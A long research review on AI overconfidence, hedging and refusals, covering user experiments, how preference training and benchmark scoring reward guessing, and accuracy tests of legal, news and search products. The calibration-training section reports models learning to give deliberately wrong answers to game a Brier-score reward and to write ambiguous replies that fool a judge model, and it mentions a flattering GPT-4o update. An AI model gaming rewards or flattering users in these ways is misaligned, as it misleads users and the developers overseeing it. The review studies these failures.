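Using a language model can make people both more accurate and more overconfident. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people yes-or-no reasoning questions and had them estimate the probability that each of their answers was right. Some participants then saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1 and could revise their own. Others also saw how confident the model was, and a control group could revise without help.

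Seeing a model's answer, with or without its stated confidence, raised participants' accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. Participants were overconfident by about 4 points at the start. Seeing the answer alone increased their overconfidence by 4.2 points, and seeing it with the model's stated confidence increased it by 7.6. The models were far more overconfident than the participants, so displaying their confidence gave people a misleading number to copy.

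People who had been unsure of their answers changed most. When they saw both the answer and the model's confidence, their accuracy rose by 11.9 points and their overconfidence by 14.1, so their confidence must have risen by about 26 points. Someone who only needs to choose yes or no benefits from the extra accuracy, but someone who decides how much money to stake on the answer may lose more through overconfidence than they gain.

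Access to AI may also make people less willing to admit that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a later experiment with no money at stake, access to AI lowered the share of right answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9.

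These results describe what happens when an AI system is nearly always wrong, which is not normal. When the researchers tested GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. The experiments also had no version in which the AI hedged, so they are evidence about the effect of having an answer available at all, but don't establish that confident wording caused that effect.

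### Short tasks and small stakes

Most of this research used paid volunteers, who answered questions that didn't affect their lives in short sessions. Kim's participants typically took about 20 minutes and earned $5, and Nahar's took about 17 minutes and earned $2.94. People paid a fixed sum have a reason to accept an answer and move on, and less reason to check it than a patient with a worrying symptom. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how much people over-rely on chatbots for important questions, but they may describe fairly well how people treat the many chatbot answers they don't care much about.

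Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether money makes people more careful. Participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In an experiment that reminded them of this before every question, people with AI consulted it less, and the share of questions they declined to answer rose from 2% to 8%. People without AI declined to answer 41% under the same rules. The incentive also raised the accuracy of people with AI from 11% to 16%. Participants could gain or lose at most 60 cents over the six questions, so higher stakes might have a larger effect.

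Experience could also help, since someone who uses a chatbot every day may learn which subjects it handles badly, which is hard to do in one session. But users of a credence good may never find out which answers were wrong, and even the participants in Erlei and colleagues' experimental market improved only slightly with experience.

The error rates in these experiments were also unrealistically high. Half of the AI answers were wrong in Kim's experiment, and half of the answers other than refusals were wrong in Nahar's. An experiment with two errors in a hundred answers would be closer to ordinary use of a good chatbot in late 2026, though it would need many more participants or much longer sessions.

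*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) identifies another limitation, which is that most studies record only whether people accept or reject an answer. Such results would not show that a confident error had made someone slightly surer of a false belief.

### Which chatbot people would choose

The evidence that people prefer a confident source is more mixed for chatbots than for the fictional financial advisers. Personal hedges reduced people's desire to use Kim's search engine by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, though they did not significantly change how trustworthy people thought it was. Impersonal hedges did not reduce that desire, but people who saw them still agreed with fewer of the hedged answers (70.9%) than the unhedged ones (84.7%). A company might therefore be able to make users more careful without making its product less attractive. However, the impersonal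 hedges helped only when the search engine's answer was wrong, raising people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. When the answer was right, they lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%.

Moderate hedging may even make a product more appealing. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* summarises a word-guessing experiment with 156 people, in which suitably expressed uncertainty produced more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than very confident wording. People probably expect some doubt in a guessing game, so the result may not extend to someone who asks a chatbot for a drug dose.

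Refusing to answer is much less popular than hedging. Nahar and colleagues showed 18 responses to each of five groups of participants. In one group the AI never refused, and in the others it refused two or four times, with or without a reason. People were most satisfied with true answers, then with false answers, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they recognised the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2 out of 5. Giving a reason raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare but made no significant difference when they were more frequent.

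Yet people's overall opinion of the system, including whether they intended to use it, did not differ significantly between the five groups. The exception was people who strongly dislike uncertainty, who rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale than the systems that sometimes did. An occasional refusal may therefore annoy users without driving most of them away. A company that trains its models on ratings of individual answers could still teach them to avoid refusals, because the annoyance lowers those ratings even if it doesn't change customers' opinion of the product.

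Participants also did not rate a system's answers as more accurate when it refused some questions. They were right in this experiment, because half of the answers given were false whether or not the system sometimes refused. Users might come to value refusals that mainly replaced likely errors, as Product B's did, if they could see the benefit.

Kim and Nahar both measured intentions, and each participant rated only one system. Someone who is content with a cautious chatbot might still switch to a more confident one if both were available. Preferences may also fail to predict behaviour. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* reports a 2026 experiment with 572 participants, some of whom had to decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after discussing it with ChatGPT-5.5, another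 person or nobody. That decision was about generosity rather than facts or products, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who rate a system favourably will buy it.

Few if any published experiments test whether people repeatedly choose a confident chatbot over a hedging one, pay for it, or keep subscribing to it. The claim that confidence wins customers therefore rests mostly on ratings, stated intentions and analogies with human advisers.

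*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised models, offers a suitable method. Participants talk to four assistants and state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then pick one assistant at random. Anyone who bid at least its cost price gets the subscription at that price, and anyone who bid less gets nothing. Because the bid doesn't affect the price, participants do best by bidding honestly. If a subscription costs £3, a person who values it at £4 but bids £2 misses a good deal, while a person who values it at £2 but bids £4 has to overpay. Researchers could use the same procedure to compare what people would pay for one model with and without hedges. Repeating it after a few weeks of use would show whether people who had caught the confident version in an error would still pay as much for it.

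## Experiments on models: how training and scoring reward guessing

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of answers, so people's preference for confident answers can change how a model writes as well as which product they choose. Developers also test their models constantly, and most of the tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Researchers have studied the tests far more closely than the ratings.

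### How preference training works

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) divides preference training into three stages. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. Human raters then compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will pick. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

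Training can introduce a preference for confident answers when raters compare responses. A rater who doesn't know the correct answer and has no time to look it up has to judge by tone and completeness. If hedged answers lose more often than they should, the reward model learns to score them lower, even on questions no rater has seen.

The last stage can then turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Suppose a model writes a confident version of an answer half the time and a hedged version the other half, and raters pick the confident version 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Developers usually limit how far training can move the model from its earlier behaviour. In the standard mathematical treatment, β sets the strength of this limit, and training that runs to completion multiplies the odds of the confident version by 1.5 to the power of 1/β. With β at 0.1, the odds become about 58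 to 1, and the model writes the confident version 98% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this point, and raters also punish confident errors when they notice them. But the calculation shows how a model can come to favour confident answers far more strongly than its raters do.

Few studies have directly measured what raters prefer. *Relying on the Unreliable*, the study that compared people's reliance on different phrases, also examined preference data used in training and found a bias against answers that express uncertainty. *I-CALM* (2026), a paper about teaching models to abstain, cites earlier work showing that preference training can amplify overconfident language. DeVilling asserts that raters penalise answers that admit doubt, but reports no measurements. Little is public about how raters at the leading companies treat hedges today, and a company could instruct its raters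 to reward justified hedges.

Older evidence suggests that later training can damage calibration. OpenAI's preprint of September 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reprints a comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, which is used in the last stage of training. The probabilities that GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right before this stage, but matched less well afterwards. The comparison covers a 2023 model's internal probabilities, not its wording, and doesn't separate the raters' influence from the rest of the training. According to the preprint, preference training also reduces some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The same procedure may therefore remove some errors while making a model's confidence a less reliable guide to the errors that remain.

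### Errors that begin in pretraining

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, is the final version of the preprint's argument. The argument starts with pretraining, before any rater is involved, and compares writing an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate when it sorts a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors. The exact bound subtracts two terms, which are small when a question has many possible wrong answers and when the model closely matches its training text.

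A model that knows nothing about a stranger's birthday can do no better than guess at random whether a proposed date is right. It will misjudge half of these dates, so nearly all the birthdays it writes will be wrong. For arbitrary facts like these, the proof implies that the hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear many times.

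The result holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. It also means that some loss of calibration is desirable, because a pretrained model has to depart from the patterns of its training text to say "I don't know" where people usually write a date. Later training could teach it to do that, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage such answers.

### When a guess pays

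Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing raises the expected score however small *p* is.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. A guess with probability *p* of being correct then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, an error loses 3 points. (The preprint gives this penalty as 2 in one place, but its formula and the final version give 3.) A guess with a 30% chance of being correct scores 0.3 on average without the penalty and 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 with it, so under the penalty the model does better to abstain.

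| Threshold *t* | Cost of an error | Expected score of a guess at 30% confidence | Expected score of a guess at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Many human exams have penalized wrong answers. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. A model told the penalty can adjust how readily it guesses, as students do. No single penalty suits every use, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift.

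Researchers tested how scoring affects the appeal of a simple safeguard, in which a model answers a question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. They tried it on four leading models of late 2025, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers were calculated by subtracting one published score from another, so they may be off by a point.

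| | Right | Right, with check | Wrong | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For every hundred questions, the check removed about 30 of GPT-5's wrong answers and seven of its right ones. Many users would welcome that trade, but on a leaderboard that reports only accuracy, GPT-5 would drop from 49 to 42 percent. The check also uses more computation, because the model has to run three times.

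When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The improvement at zero is less impressive because the researchers changed the check there to choose the better of two answers and never abstain. Stating the penalty was not enough to make the models cautious. Without the check, all four scored below zero when an error lost 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

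*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also revisits the comparison between OpenAI's o4-mini and its successor, GPT-5-mini. In a new run of SimpleQA, o4-mini again had higher accuracy but made far more errors. With instructions to guess every time, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. The newer model could therefore answer slightly more questions correctly, but ordinary scoring made it look worse because it declined to answer when uncertain.

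Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of open rubrics, which is that users rarely tell a chatbot how serious an error would be. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use by testing products that search a collection of documents before answering, without disclosing the scoring rule to them. It deducts 4 points per error, which makes answering worthwhile only above 80% confidence. Because the products don't have this information, their scores reflect the caution that customers get.

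### Which tests reward guessing

For the preprint, the researchers examined ten influential benchmarks, or standard tests, as they stood in June 2025. They included GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (questions from dozens of academic fields). Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses another language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so a false answer could score higher than an honest "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that four older benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, also give no credit for abstaining.

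A benchmark can influence a model without being part of its training, because developers keep the versions that score well. The influence is more direct when developers train on the questions, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* describes for GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. In one common method, a model writes several answers to a question, and training encourages those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model writes eight answers, of which two are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. The wrong answers and "I don't know" are equally far below it, so training discourages them equally. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the average drops to −1.625, so "I don't know" scores well above it and training encourages the model to abstain.

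The *Nature* article of April 2026 gives the same verdict on the ten benchmarks, though it relies on the 2025 review. It is unclear whether any of the benchmarks has since changed its scoring rules. The clearest change has come from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced its test of 6,000 difficult questions and cited the preprint as a reason to penalise wrong guesses. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and loses nothing by declining. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

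The company then added this test to its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. The Decoder reported that version 4 of the index dropped three older tests, including MMLU-Pro. VentureBeat reported that the new test's accuracy score and hallucination rate each counted for 6.25% of the total. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions a model doesn't answer correctly. If each percentage point of this rate counts as one point before weighting, cutting the rate by 40 percentage points would add 2.5 points to a model's total, more than the two points that separated first place from third. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a more recent version of the index, which still includes the test as one of nine.

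A penalty of one point is still mild, because it rewards any guess with a better than even chance of being right. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly, more than half of those it failed to get right. With a penalty of 3 points per error, its score would be about 43. The hallucination rate has the opposite weakness, since a model can lower it by declining nearly every question. The third-lowest rate on the list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

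### Training models to know their limits

Developers can also reward calibration directly by asking a model for an answer and a confidence figure, then scoring both. But the Brier score, a standard measure, can reward deliberately wrong answers. It penalizes a model by the squared gap between its stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that gives its best answer with an honest 40% confidence has an expected penalty of 0.24, but it can reduce that to zero by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

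*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports results that fit this prediction. Before training, the model got 9% of the questions right, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 51 percentage points. Training on the Brier score alone cut that gap to about 5 points, and training on a related measure, log loss, cut it to 0.5. In both cases, accuracy fell to zero, so the gap was small because the models reported low confidence in their wrong answers.

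Adding a point for each right answer removes the incentive to fail on purpose. The best answer at 40% confidence then scores 0.4 − 0.24, or 0.16, on average, while a deliberate error still scores zero. Other reward schemes in the paper avoided the collapse. One raised accuracy to 20% and narrowed the calibration gap to 16 points, so better calibration need not reduce accuracy. But the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. The training had mostly lowered the model's confidence overall, without making it a better guide to which answers users should check.

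A model can also learn to evade the penalty. *KARL* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for abstaining at the edge of its knowledge. When another language model judged whether each reply was right, wrong or an abstention, the training encouraged ambiguous replies. The judge could count such a reply as right if it contained the correct answer and as an abstention if it didn't. The researchers fixed this by first using a simple program to find phrases such as "I don't know", then sending only the remaining replies to the judge. A company that rewards hedging without a similar safeguard could end up with a chatbot whose vague replies score well but give the user very little information.

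Models that abstain may also be less appealing. DeVilling cites earlier work in which rewarding models for saying "I don't know" made them more truthful but made them seem less helpful. Similarly, Nahar's participants were least satisfied with refusals.

### Warmth and praise

Training aimed only at a model's manner can also change its accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 message pairs from real chatbot conversations and rewrote the chatbots' replies to be warmer without changing their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten pairs and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

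The paper's summary reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, but the averages in its results are lower. On plain questions, error rates rose by an average of 7.4 points across the four tests, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, in medicine. The warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals' when users mentioned a false belief of their own, and about 12 points higher when users said they were sad.

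Further checks suggest that warmth itself was responsible. The researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations with cold, direct replies, and these versions did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept nearly all of their ability on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that watched only those scores might not notice the damage. The experiment did not measure how confident the answers sounded, and it trained the models to imitate examples rather than on raters' preferences. The results are relevant because companies sell products that use warm models. Ibrahim and colleagues point to companion services such as Replika, and OpenAI had to withdraw a 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered its users.

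Instructions can change a model's manner without any training. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave arithmetic and calendar problems to GPT-OSS-20B, a freely downloadable model from OpenAI. The prompts praised either caution or confident, concise answers. The model gave four wrong but confident answers under the cautious wording and eight under the confident wording. With its reasoning set to high, it got 79% right under the cautious wording and 67% under the confident one, a difference of only three answers in 24 runs of each. At the medium setting there was no difference. The numbers are too small to establish much, but companies give their chatbots standing instructions that users don't normally see, and they could easily add a line asking for confident answers.

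### The "polite liar" argument

DeVilling argues more broadly that preference training makes language models produce "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Frankfurt distinguished this from lying, since liars care about the truth enough to hide it. Preference training rewards models for satisfying a listener, so they make polite, fluent assertions whether or not they have grounds for them. This requires no intention to deceive, because the indifference to truth comes from the reward.

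This is a philosophical claim about what the training rewards, and DeVilling's examples illustrate it but don't test it. It is strongest for questions that raters can't check, such as when a parcel will arrive. The claim that truth has no influence on the reward goes too far. Raters catch some errors, preference training has reduced some kinds of falsehood, and developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems where only correct solutions are rewarded. Even on these problems, the usual reward doesn't distinguish knowledge from a correct guess.

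DeVilling is more persuasive about the difference between calibration and honest communication. Training that improves only a model's internal probabilities would not help readers if the model still wrote flat assertions.

### How much commerce explains

Little of this requires a commercial motive. Stanford University's AI Index, an academic report, presents results from many of the same benchmarks as AI companies do. Even if those companies became charities, their researchers would probably keep comparing models by accuracy until someone changed the scoring.

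Commercial incentives have more influence over which scores reach the public. Kalai and colleagues write that SimpleQA was not designed to have accuracy as its main result, but that accuracy often becomes the headline figure. They cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example. A company that advertises accuracy alone gives its researchers a reason to avoid safeguards that lower accuracy.

The experiment by Kalai and colleagues shows that the usual scores would count against a safeguard, but not that any company has rejected one for this reason. Most of them worked at OpenAI, and they blame the whole field's grading habits, which is convenient for a company that critics accuse of putting sales first. That doesn't affect the mathematics, but it is a reason to want evidence from other sources about how companies choose between versions of a model.

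Changes to leaderboards offer some indirect evidence. When the Intelligence Index began to count hallucinations, VentureBeat reported rates of 88% and 85% for Google's models, well above their rivals'. By December 2026, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rates on Artificial Analysis' list, at 4%. The new scoring may not have caused the fall, because Artificial Analysis had changed the questions in October and Google may have had other reasons to make its models more cautious. If it did contribute, competition for leaderboard rank led Google's models to abstain more often instead of guessing.

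## Tests of products: measured accuracy against claimed or expressed certainty

People who read a chatbot's answer see its wording and may remember what the company advertised, but they usually don't know how the model ranks on any leaderboard. Researchers can test whether the wording or the advertising is a good guide to accuracy by checking many answers and comparing the errors with how sure the answers sounded or with what the company claimed.

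### How often wrong answers carry a hedge

Sadi and colleagues ran one of the newest tests, in November 2026. They tested Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Each model received 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one missing an essential detail. For example, "this chief" replaced Geronimo's name in a question about which tribe he led. The researchers checked the answers and sorted their wording into three levels: hedged, plain or mildly qualified, and emphatic.

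Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge, but only 2.1% were emphatic. Most were plain statements, as were most of the correct answers.

Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but they were too rare for hedging to be much use as a filter. Going by the published rates, a user who discarded every hedged answer would have lowered the error rate only from about 44% to 40%, and would have lost roughly 70 right answers along with 130 wrong ones.

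Sadi and colleagues measured how well the models' hedging separated wrong answers from right ones, and found an AUROC of 0.56. This means that someone who took one right and one wrong answer at random and guessed that the more tentative one was wrong, tossing a coin if both sounded equally sure, would be correct 56% of the time. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The score is low because the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so in about 70% of such pairs the hedging doesn't distinguish the two answers. The internal probabilities of the older models studied by Steyvers and colleagues scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same kind of comparison.

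The incomplete questions are a harder test, because a careful assistant would ask what the user meant. The models asked or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for complete questions. Yet they hedged these wrong answers about as often as their other wrong answers. Only 27 of 471 answers mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed.

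The error rates are not typical of ordinary use. Fourteen questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models weren't given, and many others came from a test designed to trap models with common misconceptions. The researchers also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. Gemma 3 27B left 81% of its wrong answers unhedged, compared with 61% for the newer Gemma 4 31B. That is an improvement only if Gemma 4 did not also hedge more of its right answers.

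The same five models warned about danger much more often. In a separate set of questions, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia, they included a safety caveat in about 91% of answers to anonymous users and 99% of answers to people who said they were patients. These caveats concern the subject, so they don't help a reader judge whether the answer is right. Neither does a standard health warning, wherever a company places it.

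### Asking for a confidence figure

If a chatbot's answer contains no hedge, the user can ask how sure it is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) gives a reason to distrust the reply. The researchers gave six freely downloadable models multiple-choice questions with an answer already filled in, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. They then measured each model's confidence in that answer in three ways, one of which was to ask for a percentage.

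The models' average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on the method, when the answer appeared to be their own than when it appeared to be the user's. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, showed a difference of 8 to 22 points. The answers were identical in both versions, so the attribution alone must have caused the difference. A tendency to flatter users should have had the opposite effect.

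Only one of the four options for each question is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared to come from the user. A company that wanted to display confidence figures could therefore easily improve them by having the model rate each answer as if a user had written it, but the figures would still be too high.

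A model may describe a probability with the wrong phrase even when it has the correct number. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, on simulated forecasts of events such as floods, cancer and severe drug reactions. The models chose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", to describe how likely each event was, and another phrase to describe how uncertain the forecast was. They usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same forecast again, but their phrases did not reliably follow the order of the probabilities, so a model might call one event "likely" and a more probable one "unlikely". They did worse at describing uncertainty than likelihood, and giving them the exact figures instead of raw data did not solve the problem. Six of the nine models were very small, so the overall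 result is a poor guide to the best commercial products.

### Legal tools sold as free of hallucinations

A 2024 test of legal research tools directly compared advertising with measured accuracy. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sell lawyers access to databases of cases and statutes, and both began adding chatbots in 2023. The chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches the database and passes the documents it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

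In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to three of these products between March and May of that year. They had registered the questions in advance so they couldn't select the ones that produced the worst answers. Some questions came from bar exam preparation, some concerned laws that had changed or differed between courts, and some contained a deliberate mistake. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted refusals and answers without proper sources as incomplete.

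| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a legal database, so the companies were right that retrieval helped. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI shared the lowest hallucination rate, but Lexis+ AI was more reliable. Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers, and nearly half of them contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

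Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for a rule about repaying fraudulent loans, but the court had held the opposite. A lawyer who clicked on such a citation would find a real decision and might not read far enough to discover the mistake. LexisNexis later explained that its advertisement promised only that its linked citations were free of hallucinations, not that its answers were perfect. If that means only that every linked case exists, the promise could be true even when the description of a case is false, though a lawyer who read "100% hallucination-free" could easily have expected more.

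Thomson Reuters objected to the first version of the study, which had tested Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main research tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the executive's "nearly zero" claim had referred to the untested product. The company had refused three requests for access to that product. After the criticism it gave the researchers access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as the one they had already tested. According to TaxProf Blog, Thomson Reuters maintained that its internal tests showed lower rates. LexisNexis publicized the study in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), which advertised accurate responses at more than three times the rate of a Thomson Reuters product.

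These results are for older products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the study came before LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released a new version of CoCounsel that August. The output of newer products still needs checking. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) describes an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, although one brief is not enough to estimate an error rate.

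### Later tests of legal answers

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested later tools from the same two companies, including Protégé, on a narrower task. Both companies advertise tools that compare the laws of all 50 US states within minutes, and Westlaw promises "current and thorough findings". The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and LexisNexis' answered 64%, while always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. The tools erred in opposite directions, with Westlaw's reporting 596 provisions that the official answer key did not list and LexisNexis' missing 71% of the provisions the key did list.

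This comparison calls for caution, partly because some of the researchers had helped build STARA, a rival tool that scored 83%. The researchers found omissions in the answer key, which government lawyers had compiled, but corrected it fully only for STARA, raising its score to 92%. In a sample of the disputed answers, five of Westlaw's 47 and three of LexisNexis' eight were right, so a full correction would probably have helped the commercial tools less than it helped STARA. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut background information. This put Westlaw at a disadvantage in the comparison, but its customers have the same limit.

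Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a broader test, produced much better results. It compared ChatGPT and three specialised legal tools with lawyers working without generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 research questions and model answers, and lawyers and librarians graded the responses without knowing who or what had produced them. In July 2025, the legal tools scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The lawyers scored lower on accuracy, sources and presentation, though their shorter answers may have lowered their scores. They also received fewer zeros than the AI products.

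The products in the Vals test came from companies that agreed to take part and could withdraw before publication. None came from Thomson Reuters or LexisNexis. Buyers who reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom assumed would take that absence as a bad sign, but a company may also be absent because it dislikes the method. At least one of the participants is also a Vals AI customer.

General-purpose chatbots have improved greatly but unevenly. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, asked eight ChatGPT models to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 models were invented or attached the wrong name to a real reference. That rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If errors occur independently, a document with ten citations would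 contain at least one error about 12% of the time at GPT-4o's rate and about half the time at GPT-5.1's. The newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones, which are harder to check.

These errors still reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The total shows that many people, including some trained lawyers, submitted citations they had not checked. The increase doesn't mean that models have become less accurate, since much of it could come from more people using chatbots for legal work, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented cases.

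### News and search answers

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, organised one of the largest checks of chatbots' news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and judged that 45% had at least one significant problem (*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*). Fewer answers, 20%, had major errors of accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information. Problems with sources were more common, at 31%, and were the main reason Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers.

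Poor sourcing can give an answer more authority than it deserves. Readers are likely to trust a claim more when it is credited to the BBC, so crediting the BBC with something it never reported is worse than citing no source.

The assistants had improved since a smaller BBC study published in February 2025. The EBU reports that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in the part of the new test that the BBC could compare with the old one. Broadcasters have a stake in the results, because chatbots compete with them for audiences and the EBU has been pressing regulators to act. They are also best placed to know whether a chatbot has misreported their work. The EBU said in October 2025 that it hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis.

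Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above search results, have also become more accurate, but their correct answers have become harder to verify from the linked pages. Oumi, an AI start-up, tested them for The New York Times with 4,326 searches. According to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*, 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers that users could not fully verify from those pages rose from 37% to 56%.

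Together, those figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and supported by their links fell from about 54% to 40%. Users who never clicked the links were better off in February, but those who did would more often have found that the page did not support a correct answer, which would have made wrong answers harder to spot.

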